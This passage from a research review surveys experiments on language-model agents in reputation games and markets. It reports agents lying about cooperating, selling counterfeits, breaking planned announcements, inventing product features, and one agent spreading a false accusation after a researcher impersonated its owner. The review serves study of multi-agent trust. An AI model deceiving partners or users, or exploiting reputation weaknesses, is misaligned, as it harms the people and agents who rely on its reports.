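In one justification, a Qwen agent reasoned that it could defect, claim to have cooperated, and rely on later donors being unsure which report to believe. Zhu and colleagues call this short-sighted because populations of such agents earned little. But that compares a population of liars with a population of honest agents. Whether deception can spread from a few agents depends on what one liar would earn among honest agents, which this comparison doesn't show.

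Recipients sometimes posted false reports too. In one case, a Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused to help it. In another, a Qwen agent condemned a donor who had helped. Cooperation continued despite some false reports, but agents who misreport at random do less damage than agents who choose which reports to falsify.

None of the planted attackers tried to earn trust before cheating. Suppose an agent helps in its first three turns as donor and refuses in the fourth, after its last turn as recipient. Without discounting, it earns 17, compared with 16 for an agent that always helps, and gossip about the refusal comes too late to reduce its earnings. A cheat might also learn which messages to send. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained agents that don't use language models to choose both actions and gossip for their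 own profit. Such an agent would be harder to detect than one that always defects.

ALIGN also can't show whether a denser network exposes cheats sooner, because every message reaches all nine agents at once, as if they were all directly connected. Agents don't rely on contacts to pass on warnings, and a cheat can't move to a part of the network where its record is unknown. Some of the averages are also uncertain, with only five seeds per condition and standard errors of 22 and 24 percentage points for Gemini and Qwen with gossip.

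### Different models judge by different rules

Agents that share every message can still disagree about who deserves help. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge people who had helped or refused to help somebody. They varied the names, the situation and the recipient's reputation across 43,200 prompts, then identified the assessment rule closest to each model's answers.

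Nearly all the models rated helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad. Their ratings differed when the recipient was bad. Most fell between image scoring and simple standing, with newer and larger versions tending towards simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging, while Gemma 2 27B mixed image scoring with shunning. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule. Nearly all the models' ratings also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, and even more with the situation.

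Pires and colleagues put these rules into a mathematical model of 100 agents with b/c = 5. When everyone shared one opinion of each agent, cooperation was about 96% under rules close to stern judging, 75% under those close to simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. When agents judged privately, Llama 3.3 70B's rule produced almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount. The best judge for a central reputation system may therefore be a poor choice for agents who keep separate records.

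Instructions can change a model's rule, though not always for the better. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all the models they tested this way moved towards image scoring, even though it produces less cooperation than stern judging or simple standing when reputations are public.

These differences matter most when agents running on different models meet. If a donor refuses to give to a known cheat, an agent using Llama 3.3 70B will usually approve, while one using Claude 3.5 Haiku will usually disapprove. ALIGN compares populations that each use one model, so the agents in a population probably shared a rule for judging refusals as well as a log. A mixed population might agree less often about whom to shut out.

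### Newer models in mixed populations

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reputation in mixed populations that included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Agents changed partners every round and saw accurate records of recent play, but they couldn't gossip. The four games included a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent could give up 1 point to give its partner 2. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, which was high enough for cooperation to be stable in theory.

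Payoffs are measured on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The populations reached 7% without any records, 32% when agents saw their partners' past interactions, and 23% when they also saw what those partners' earlier partners had done. The extra information seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but there is no sign that it helped these populations, though the drop from 32% to 23% is small compared with the variation in the results. Agents who met the same partner repeatedly reached 59%.

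Tewolde and colleagues used different games from ALIGN, with smaller gains from cooperation and no written judgements, and their agents had to deal with other models. The contrast between the two studies therefore doesn't show that newer models respond less to reputation. But accurate records alone were clearly not enough for Tewolde and colleagues' agents to cooperate reliably.

The agents punished visible cheats, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. This gives honest agents little reason to build a reputation and cheats a good reason to start again under a new name.

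## Do language-model agents exploit reputation systems?

In the ALIGN tests, the cheats defected because Zhu and colleagues had programmed them to. Other researchers have given agents an ordinary goal, such as making money, to see whether they find the weak points of a reputation system by themselves. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in a simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*.

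### A market in which fraud pays more than honesty

Each market has ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, and lasts ten rounds. Sellers separately choose what quality to make and what quality to advertise. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's past ratings, and learn the true quality only after paying. New ratings appear after a delay. In later rounds, sellers can re-enter the market with a clean record. Sellers are told to maximise profit and that they may advertise any quality, but they aren't told to cheat.

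The platform fixes the price at $8 for goods advertised as high quality and $3 for goods advertised as low quality. High-quality goods cost $4 to make and are worth $12 to a buyer, while low-quality goods cost $2 and are worth $4.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit per unit | Buyer's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high quality | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low quality | $1 | $1 |
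| Sells low quality as high quality | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells high quality as low quality | −$1 | $9 |

The temptation to deceive is larger than it appears from these figures, because a seller can spend only $18 per round on production. That budget covers four high-quality units, which earn $16, or nine low-quality units, which earn $54 if the seller passes them all off as high quality.

Ratings did not reduce this temptation. Buyers had so much money that they bought every unit on sale, so a seller with terrible ratings sold as much as one with perfect ratings, and at the same price. The sellers, however, had been told that a higher rating might attract more buyers. The market therefore shows how GPT-4o behaves when ratings don't matter but it has been told they may, and can't show whether an effective reputation system deters fraud.

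Lei and colleagues point out that a seller that understood the market and wanted only profit would have cheated on every unit from the first round, so they treat any honesty as a finding about the model. In their main comparison, about 13% of sales under reputation alone were counterfeits (low-quality goods sold as high quality).

### What sellers said they would do

To measure sellers' intentions, Lei and colleagues asked every seller in every round about each of five weaknesses of reputation systems, taken from Kerr and Cohen's work. Each question offered an exploitative answer and an honest one. The program kept the questions and answers out of the sellers' memory so they wouldn't affect later decisions. The table shows how often sellers chose the exploitative answer, averaged over five runs.

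| Weakness | Exploitative answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| The market is about to close | Sell low quality in the final round | 100% |
| Sellers can re-enter | Drop a name with bad reviews and start again | 63% |
| New sellers have no record | Sell low quality while buyers know nothing | 43% |
| Sellers can buy a reputation cheaply | Cut prices to gain good ratings fast, perhaps for later use | 23% |
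| Ratings arrive late | Cheat before the bad ratings appear | 16% |

Sellers were most willing to cheat when they had no future income to lose. The same may be true of human sellers on eBay before they leave, and it was true of ALIGN's reasoning models when they knew which round was the last.

But asking sellers about an opportunity can also suggest it to them. The question about closing had sellers imagine that their reputation would be deleted, then offered low quality as a way to maximise their final profit. The question about re-entry described them as having many bad reviews because of past fraud, whatever their real record. The question about cheap reputations concerned price cuts, which the market didn't allow.

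The wording may also explain part of the gap between 100% and 16%. The exploitative answer was a plan to "act dishonestly" in the question about late ratings, but only a switch to low quality in the question about closing.

The sellers' behavior supports some of these answers better than others. Sellers re-entered the market 10.6 times per run on average, or about once per seller, without any question prompting them. However, their instructions listed re-entry as one of the possible actions, and it gained them nothing in a market where ratings didn't affect sales.

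The plan to cheat at the end was less evident in the sellers' behavior. In the main comparison, the ten sellers together made about 48 low-quality units in the first round and between 10 and 13 in each later round, including the last, when they could have made 90. They did write about deception more often in their reasoning in rounds 8 to 10. The high first-round figure fits the plan to exploit buyers' early ignorance, but it includes low-quality goods that sellers advertised honestly.

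The amount of fraud also varied widely between two sets of runs that both used markets with reputation alone. Sellers listed 132 counterfeits per run in the experiment on intentions and 46 in the main comparison. Each set had only five runs, and all of them used a single model released in 2024, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to what other agents would do.

### Staking money on a claim

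In the other half of the main comparison, sellers could attach a warrant to their goods, which is money staked on a claim and lost if the claim is shown to be false. The stake on a claim of high quality was $8. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the stake if the goods were low quality. A seller caught this way lost $2 on the sale instead of earning $6.

Let k be the chance that a buyer challenges a false claim. A warranted counterfeit then earns 6 − 8k on average, which is less than the $4 from honest high quality if

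k > 1/4.

If buyers challenge a tenth of false claims, for example, a counterfeit still earns $5.20. If they challenge half, it earns $2.

This threshold is based on comparing one unit with another. A seller with $18 to spend chooses between nine counterfeits and an honest mix of four high-quality units and one low-quality unit. The honest mix earns $17, so fraud is less profitable only if 9(6 − 8k) < 17, which requires buyers to challenge just over half of false claims. Buyers should still reach that rate easily, because a cheated buyer gains $7 by challenging.

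Counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 per run to 14.0 when warrants were available. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485. The drop in fraud directly accounts for only about 18% of the buyers' improvement. Most of the rest came from sellers making more genuine high-quality goods (365 units instead of 216). Without warrants, sellers left more than a third of their production budget unspent.

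The reported totals exactly match a market in which no seller ever lost a stake, so sellers didn't learn honesty by losing stakes. The 14 counterfeits per run earned $84, the full $6 each. Either sellers left their false claims unwarranted or buyers didn't challenge them. Sellers could safely leave a false claim unwarranted because buyers bought everything anyway, and Lei and colleagues note that a rational seller would have done so.

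The rules therefore seem to have changed how GPT-4o approached the task without making fraud less profitable in practice. Sellers' written reasoning fits this explanation, as it was mostly about repairing trust after bad ratings under reputation alone, and mostly about quality and truthful advertising with warrants. The instructions in the warrant market also stated the penalty for misleading claims, which may have made the model more honest. A model better at maximizing profit might still lie without a warrant, since doing so still earns $6.

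### Warrants under economic pressure

Lei and colleagues then posted messages in the sellers' chat channel to put them under financial pressure. The table gives the average number of counterfeits sold per run.

| Message to sellers | Reputation only | Reputation and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Competitors have started a price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
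| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warrants made almost no difference in the price war, which consisted of a message claiming that competitors had cut their prices by 18% to 25%. The platform fixed all prices, so margins couldn't fall. This contradicts Lei and colleagues' suggestion that lower margins made honesty less attractive.

The results under reputation alone are just as puzzling. Sellers under pressure cheated far less than sellers who received no message, which left little fraud for warrants to prevent. The number of counterfeits also varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 6.6 and 7.8 in the price war) that five runs can't show whether warrants stopped working.

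### False declarations among neighbours

Every buyer in TruthMarketTwin can see every seller's ratings. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied agents that know only about their neighbours. They placed 20 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, on a random network. Each agent was linked to five others on average, so the network had about a quarter of all possible links.

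The agents play a survival game of up to 40 turns. Each has industry and weapons, and can attack one neighbour per turn. If the attacker is stronger, it takes some of the neighbour's industry. Industry and weapons use up a shared natural resource, and everyone loses if it runs out. The prompt included the false claim that agents could regenerate this resource.

Before each turn, agents could tell their neighbours whom, if anyone, they would attack next. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents then did. They found that 44% of declarations were false when the prompt contained nothing about lying, and 65% were false when it permitted lying.

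Agents made three kinds of false declaration: threatening an attack and not carrying it out (a bluff), naming one target and attacking another (a diversion), and promising peace and then attacking (a backstab). Permission to lie raised diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations, and raised bluffs only modestly. Backstabs made up between 0.4% and 2% of declarations. Agents must have broken a higher percentage of their peace promises than this, since many declarations were threats.

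In some runs, agents also saw a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been. The overall rate of false declarations hardly changed, but backstabs became rarer. The share of the shared resource left at the end rose from 40% to 54% without permission to lie, and from 46% to 61% with it. The resource ran out in 13% of runs without these summaries and in none of the runs with them.

Agents were hardly more honest, so greater honesty can't explain most of this improvement. More of the resource also survived when agents had permission to lie, even though they lied much more. A false threat may do little harm in this game, and may even help if it leads to fewer attacks on the agent that makes it. Each condition had few runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

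The game also gives agents little reason to protect a record of truthfulness. Agents can't withhold help from a neighbour that lies, as they can in the donation game, and they can't drop it. They can only disbelieve its next declaration or attack it.

The experiment doesn't show how density affects lying, because the average number of neighbours per agent was always five. But information about neighbours had more than one use. In an earlier set of 96 runs, agents that could see their neighbours' industry and weapons attacked almost three times as often as agents that couldn't, probably because they could pick out weak targets. They also left 23% of the shared resource intact, compared with 4% for agents without that information.

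### Lies and changes of plan

An agent whose declaration turns out to be false may have changed its plan rather than lied, because a full turn passes before it acts, and by then its target may have become stronger or left the game. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what the agent intended when it made the declaration.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. They counted a deception as planned if the agent planned one action, announced another and then broke its announcement. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games, with five agents playing ten rounds, and repeated each condition 20 times.

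In the conditions where agents broke the most announcements, they had planned more than 90% of the breaches. One was the diner's dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering an expensive meal. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in that game. But in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everybody loses, it had planned only 4.5% of its breaches. The objection that agents simply change their minds is therefore wrong for some games and right for others, and Bhandary and colleagues' data are not enough to tell which kind their game is. The private plans are also imperfect evidence, because the prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested to the agent that the two could differ.

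Broken announcements don't always hurt anyone. Llama agents playing the diner's dilemma among themselves broke 98% of their announcements by announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones. They earned 2.99 points per round, while the GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00.

Agents in this experiment rated how much they trusted one another after every round and saw their own ratings in the next. Their announcements sometimes became more honest. In a game with a common pot, GPT-5.2 and Claude agents went against nearly all their announcements in the first round, but 10% or fewer by the end. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents went against at least 90% of theirs in all ten rounds, although they had almost no trust in each other.

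Agents can build an excellent record of truthfulness without cooperating. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 agents, everyone at first promised to order cheap meals but ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive meals they ordered. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but the agents still earned 2.00 points each.

Llama agents did worst in groups that mixed different models, apparently because they believed the other models' announcements. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, against 2.62 for the Claude agents. The gap lasted all ten rounds, even though the Llama agents saw every broken promise.

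### Consumers who keep going back

Victims of fraud in a market also need to act on what they learn. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests this in markets for expert services, such as medical treatment or car repair, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Four experts and four consumers, all running on GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Each consumer had either a small problem or a big one, and only the expert knew which.

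A cheap treatment cures only small problems, while an expensive one cures big ones too. Experts can undertreat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, overtreat by giving the expensive treatment for a small problem, or overcharge by giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.

In the markets with reputation, experts kept the same label throughout, so consumers could recognise an expert who had cheated them. In the other markets, the labels changed every round. Consumers never heard about one another's experiences, so the experiment tests only whether agents learn from their own. The table compares the results with those of people in a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

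| Experts | Undertreatment without reputation | Undertreatment with reputation | Overcharging without reputation | Overcharging with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 7% | 7% |

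One sentence in the prompt reduced fraud from nearly all cases to very few, while reputation had small and inconsistent effects. When experts were self-interested, reputation lowered consumers' combined earnings over the 16 rounds from $160 to $55, less than the $102 they could have had by never buying anything. When experts had no stated goal, reputation raised consumers' earnings from $103 to $184.

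Erlei and Meub attribute the persistent fraud to how consumers chose. The consumers looked mainly at prices and kept buying once prices were low enough, without considering what the expert stood to gain. An undertreated consumer receives no benefit, so it could tell that something had gone wrong, but consumers rarely punished cheating experts enough to make them change their behaviour.

The agents also knew that the market would end after 16 rounds, which in theory makes a good reputation worthless from the start. People in the 2011 experiment faced the same rules and still became somewhat more honest. All the agents ran on one model, and agents running on other models might choose more carefully.

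### Sellers who don't connect fraud with lost sales

Cheating agents may also not change their behavior when a bad rating does reduce their income. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write listings for real products while competing with other merchants. They used four models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The agents could see only some of each product's true features and often added others. Under pressure to win sales, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, even though their instructions told them to be honest.

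Yang and colleagues then introduced a rating that fell when customers complained, and a lower rating reduced the merchant's sales. The rating alone barely changed how much the agents invented. Invention fell sharply only when the agents also received a short note after a drop in their rating, advising them to reconsider what might have caused it. The note didn't mention honesty. When agents kept this advice in memory, the false share fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had invented most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect.

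Unlike in an evolutionary model, more successful strategies didn't replace these merchants, so the penalty could work only if the merchants connected their lost sales with their false claims. Even when this connection was explained in every round, the agents wrote about correcting themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false.

The same models were also poor at planned deception. Yang and colleagues used a rating that ignored a small number of complaints, to protect honest sellers from mistaken ones. They told some agents to exploit this by lying only as much as they could without being penalised. The agents lied far too much. Between 47% and 77% of the features they added were false, and their ratings collapsed. A seller that calculated correctly would have lied a little in every round and kept a perfect rating. Agents with better judgement could therefore do less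 damage per sale but be much harder to catch.

### New names and false ratings in live markets

Re-entry matters more when sellers are software. In TruthMarketTwin, 63% of answers favoured exploiting this weakness. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a choice that human sellers also face, between staying honest and committing one large fraud before starting afresh. In the model, a better reputation raises the value of staying honest, but it also leads customers to entrust more to the agent at any one time, so the agent can steal more.

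Some of the markets that Gatta and colleagues have in mind already exist. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording the identities and ratings of AI agents on blockchains, public ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can create an identity under the standard without proving who they are.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines reputation records on three blockchains and reports widespread manipulation through fake identities. A single false rating could give an agent a reputation and cost between $0.0027 and $0.055. One reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. An agent's owner can arrange such ratings as easily as the agent can, so they show how weak the system is, but not that language models attack it on their own initiative.

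## Can a few manipulators sway a network of AI agents?

In most experiments with language-model agents, either every agent sees every message or the network's density doesn't vary. Two 2026 studies instead varied how far opinions travel or who is connected to whom. Neither includes strategic liars, but both help estimate how many manipulators it would take to mislead a population and where in the network they would do the most damage.

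### Averaging neighbours' opinions

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, used reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Each agent has an opinion of every other agent, between −1 and 1. When it sees another agent do something good or bad, it receives a signal σ of 1 or −1 and updates its opinion:

new opinion = α × old opinion + (1 − α) × σ,

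where α is the weight it gives to its old opinion. If it sees nothing relevant, its opinion stays the same. The agent then adopts the average opinion among all agents within a distance ρ, itself included. At ρ = 0 opinions stay private, and at ρ = ∞ everybody shares one average.

In the first game, 15 agents play a prisoner's dilemma in random groups of five, with payoffs equivalent to b = 2 and c = 1. Agents without reputations learned to defect. Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, and the broadcast radius made little difference. Wu and Silva suggest that constant regrouping soon lets agents observe most of the population for themselves.

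The reward formula may also explain this. At every radius, an agent's reward includes its own reputation, averaged over the whole population. If that reputation falls from 1 to −1, the agent loses 2 points per round, while defecting gains it only 1. An agent therefore gets a higher reward by cooperating even if nobody reacts to a bad reputation, so the game doesn't test whether gossip deters cheats by changing how others treat them.

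Reach mattered more in the second game, Harvest, where ten agents collect apples on a grid. Apples grow back only if some remain nearby, and agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. Observers think badly of agents who take the last apples or fire at an agent in good standing. By the end of training, agents without reputations collected about 50 apples each. Agents with reputations collected more than 110 at every radius, and they collected the most under global sharing.

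Global sharing also led agents to harvest more sustainably and to aim more accurately at rivals with bad reputations, but it made incomes less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that when everyone knows about an agent's bad reputation, repeated removals leave that agent little chance to recover. Local sharing kept most of the benefits without the extra inequality.

These agents always report their true opinions, but the averaging rule would give them little protection against a liar. Suppose everyone in Harvest has an opinion of 1 about a target agent, except for one liar that always reports −1. Under global sharing, the average falls to 0.78 after one round and below zero after six, unless someone sees the target do something good. The liar outweighs eight honest agents because it keeps reporting −1 while they revise their opinions.

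### Overturning an established convention

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured how many such stubborn agents it takes to change a population's behaviour. They used the naming game, in which two linked agents each choose one of two words and score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Passaro and colleagues simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents using rules that earlier work had extracted from four language models. These rules give the probability that a model chooses each word for every possible memory.

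GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents agreed faster on denser networks. When each of 10,000 QwQ agents had four links, agreement took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as in a fully connected population, depending on the word pair. With 16 links, it never took more than 1.8 times as long. Sixteen links per agent is 0.16% of all possible connections, so fast agreement required a moderate number of links per agent but not a dense network. Results for Llama 3.1 70B were less consistent. For three of its eleven word pairs, agents took longer to agree on denser networks. For another pair, they agreed on sparse networks with fairly evenly spread links but never when fully connected.

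Passaro and colleagues then started with 10,000 agents who all used one word and replaced some with committed agents, who always use the other word. The table shows the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. On the uneven network, about half of the agents have four or five links and a few hubs have up to 100, while on the nearly even network most agents have four or five.

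| Position of committed agents | Uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents (hubs) | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Worst-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

These figures are medians across models and word pairs. The mean for hubs on the uneven network is 9%, so some conventions were much harder to overturn than the median case.

Hubs have more influence in this simulation because they have more encounters. The simulation picks a random link for each encounter, so an agent with 40 links has ten times as many encounters as an agent with four. A rough calculation from the networks' degree distributions suggests that this explains nearly all of the difference between positions. On the uneven network, committed agents hold about a sixth of the link ends whether they are 3% of the population placed at the hubs, 16% placed at random or 35% placed at the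 edges. On the nearly even network, they hold about 13% in all three positions. Committed agents therefore seem to need a certain share of the encounters, whatever their share of the population. A manipulator without a central position could compensate by sending more messages, which is easy for software.

For most models, sparse networks were also easier to tip than fully connected populations. The next table gives the median share of randomly placed committed agents needed to displace the word a model's populations tend to prefer, and the share needed to displace the other word.

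| Model | Preferred word, four links each | Preferred word, fully connected | Other word, four links each | Other word, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 29% | 10% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 44% | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 24% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

One likely reason is that committed agents can win over small neighbourhoods first. If 12% of agents are committed and everyone has four links, about 7% of agents will have at least two committed contacts. Those agents will hear the new word in at least half of their encounters. Once they adopt it, they put pressure on their other contacts. In a fully connected population, everyone hears the new word from committed agents in only 12% of encounters. The Llama results for preferred words show the opposite pattern, so this explanation can't apply in every case.

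The threshold also depends heavily on which convention replaces which. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a pair of words for which 3% of agents in a fully connected population could force a change in one direction, while the reverse change needed 63%. Manipulators could sometimes reduce the total commitment needed by first moving the population to a third word, but fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word had this effect.

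### Would false reputations spread in the same way?

A naming convention is neither true nor false, and an agent that switches words loses nothing once its contacts have switched too. A reputation, however, is a claim about an agent's conduct and can be false. A donor who believes a false reputation may waste c on a cheat, and the target's next actions can show that the claim was wrong.

A committed agent also differs from a deceiver in that it hides nothing, incurs no cost d and gains nothing if the convention changes. The agents it meets can't identify it as the source of the trouble and so don't know to stop listening to it. A deceiver risks losing its listeners' trust, but it can adapt its story to each listener and stop deceiving before anyone becomes suspicious.

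The naming-game results are most relevant where agents copy opinions without checking them. Under rules such as stern judging, agents also have a reason to go along with a shared opinion even if it is false, much as they have a reason to use the same word as others. If false reputations spread like words in the naming game, it would take fewer liars at the hubs than elsewhere to mislead the network, and a sparse network might be easier to mislead than a dense one.

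Independent evidence makes manipulation much harder. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shared rating service called Cairn. Honest agents rated each peer by whether it had done its job, while slanderers gave everybody the lowest score. Hardly any honest agents ended up with bad reputations as long as slanderers were a clear minority, but nearly all did as slanderers approached half of the population. The threshold is far above 3% or 16% because honest agents rated their own experiences instead of repeating what they heard, so each lie counted only once.

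This protection lasts only while agents keep gathering evidence. When the simulated agents dealt only with peers above a minimum rating, Cairn almost stopped detecting bad agents. Its detection score, where 1 is perfect, was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.07 when they required the minimum rating. Shutting out badly rated agents therefore cuts off the evidence that would confirm or correct their ratings.

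### Accusations and warnings among deployed agents

An AI agent has already spread a false accusation outside a simulation. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents email accounts, a chat server and long-term memory, and had researchers try to make them misbehave. One researcher posed as an agent's owner, invented a serious accusation against somebody and told the agent to warn everyone it could. The agent emailed its contacts and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, but an unrelated suspension blocked the post. Within minutes, several participants were asking about the message.

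The impersonator needed to fool only one agent, which then passed on the false accusation in good faith. The impersonator didn't need a central position in the network, and recipients who later discovered the lie might blame the agent. The case doesn't show whether other agents would have believed the accusation, since the reported replies came from people.

Agents in the same study also shared a useful warning. A researcher had asked two of them to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. After both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel, the agent that had refused warned the other, without being told to, that the researcher was probing for access. The other agent agreed to refuse such requests in future.

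In another test, the same two agents correctly rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Each treated the other's agreement as confirmation. But both had checked the claim by asking their owner through the supposedly compromised account, which a real impostor would have controlled. As in Burt's closed circles of friends, their agreement added no independent evidence.

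These are single cases, so they can't show how often agents spread lies or warnings. In a larger experiment, agents rarely did either. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes teams that each included one planted agent, which in some teams cheated and told the others. Of the 420 other agents in those teams, 332 read its message, but none agreed with it in the team chat, and agents in only 9 of the 140 teams posted anything. In teams that mixed models, 72% of agents cheated alongside a cheating peer, 65% alongside an honest one and 60% alongside a silent one. There was no clear evidence that cheating spread among the other agents. Agents that disapproved told the user in their final report, which could help the user but didn't warn their teammates.

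### Karma and influence on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, gives every agent a public score called karma. People write the agents' instructions and can also post through agent accounts, so its data don't show only what agents do on their own.

Attention on the platform is extremely concentrated. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes in the first 12 days, close to the maximum of 1. Only about 1% of the ties between commenters and authors went both ways. In the naming game, agents at the hubs of such a network could easily switch the rest to a new convention.

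Karma is a poor guide to which agents to trust. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, studied 40 days of activity and found that the agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written four posts. Agents gave no upvotes to 97% of comments. They ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in the checklist they follow. Chard and colleagues had a language model judge three comments by each of 5,000 active agents, and its ratings were almost unrelated to the agents' karma (r = 0.02). The low ratings mostly reflected lazy or self-promoting comments, so the test measures quality more than deception.

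Studies disagree on whether agents with more karma have more followers. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no correlation (r = 0.001), while *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a moderate one (r = 0.43). Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that posts by agents with high karma were much more likely to get a response. A manipulator could therefore gain attention from a high score, even though the score is weak evidence of how it behaves.

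Manipulators can also multiply their accounts. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one person for every 88 agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that 13.7% of 27,270 agents showed at least one sign of coordination or shared control, such as posting identical text. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) documents two spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in a minute. If influence depends on the manipulators' share of conversations, as in the naming game, such campaigns could matter more than a few well-placed hubs.

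So far, posting a lot hasn't clearly changed what other agents say. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) found that 50 agents wrote 49% of the political propaganda, but 69% of the comments on such posts were neither political nor propaganda. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents barely adapted to feedback and that no agent kept its influence for long. Agents that respond so little to one another are hard to manipulate, but they are unlikely to shut out a deceptive agent when someone exposes it.

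## What makes deception unprofitable when reputation alone does not?

In McNally and Jackson's model with a constant f, cooperators keep out a lone deceiver only if it loses more help through exposure than it saves by not helping. If an exposed deceiver also suffers a penalty K, the condition becomes

q(1 − f)(b + K) > c − d.

In the earlier example where deception spreads, donors know 80% of records and a deceiver hides 80% of its defections, with b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and d = 0.15. Any one of these changes would stop the spread: lowering the share of defections hidden, f, to 0.7, raising the payoff lost to deceiving, d, to 0.27, or setting the penalty for exposure, K, at 0.7. But exposure does little to deter a deceiver who can return under a new name, so it also matters how hard it is to get a new identity.

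### Punishment when records are missing

Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, calculated how far punishment can make up for a low q. When two agents meet, the donor and the onlookers all know the recipient's reputation with probability q, and otherwise they all treat it as unknown. Donors can help, refuse, or pay e to reduce the recipient's payoff by K. If donors only refuse bad recipients, cooperation requires qb > c, the familiar threshold. If they punish them, it requires

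q(b + K) > c and q(b + K) > e.

With K = 1.5 and e no larger than c, donors need to know only one sixth of records instead of one third. Under these rules, a donor who refuses to help a known cheat but doesn't punish them gets a bad reputation, so donors can't leave the punishing to others. Donors also help recipients with unknown records, which Kim and Murase compare to the presumption of innocence. Honest newcomers therefore lose nothing, and when errors are rare, donors rarely incur e.

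Punishment backfires when honest agents get bad reputations. Kim and Murase found that if observers often assign the wrong reputation, or intended help often fails, punishment can leave everyone worse off than universal defection. It works well when observers mistake defection for help, because no honest agent suffers from that mistake. Deceivers who hide their defections cause this kind of mistake, while slanderers give honest agents bad reputations. Punishment therefore looks like a better remedy for hidden defections than for false gossip.

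Gaps in observation need no remedy if agents keep their old reputation whenever nobody sees what they do. Cooperation is then as stable as under full observation. If observers see half of all actions, reputations are updated half as often, but each one lasts twice as long and so is worth twice as much. This result assumes that agents stay in the population for a long time, agree on each other's reputations, and can't tell when someone is watching.

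### Investigating apparent cooperators

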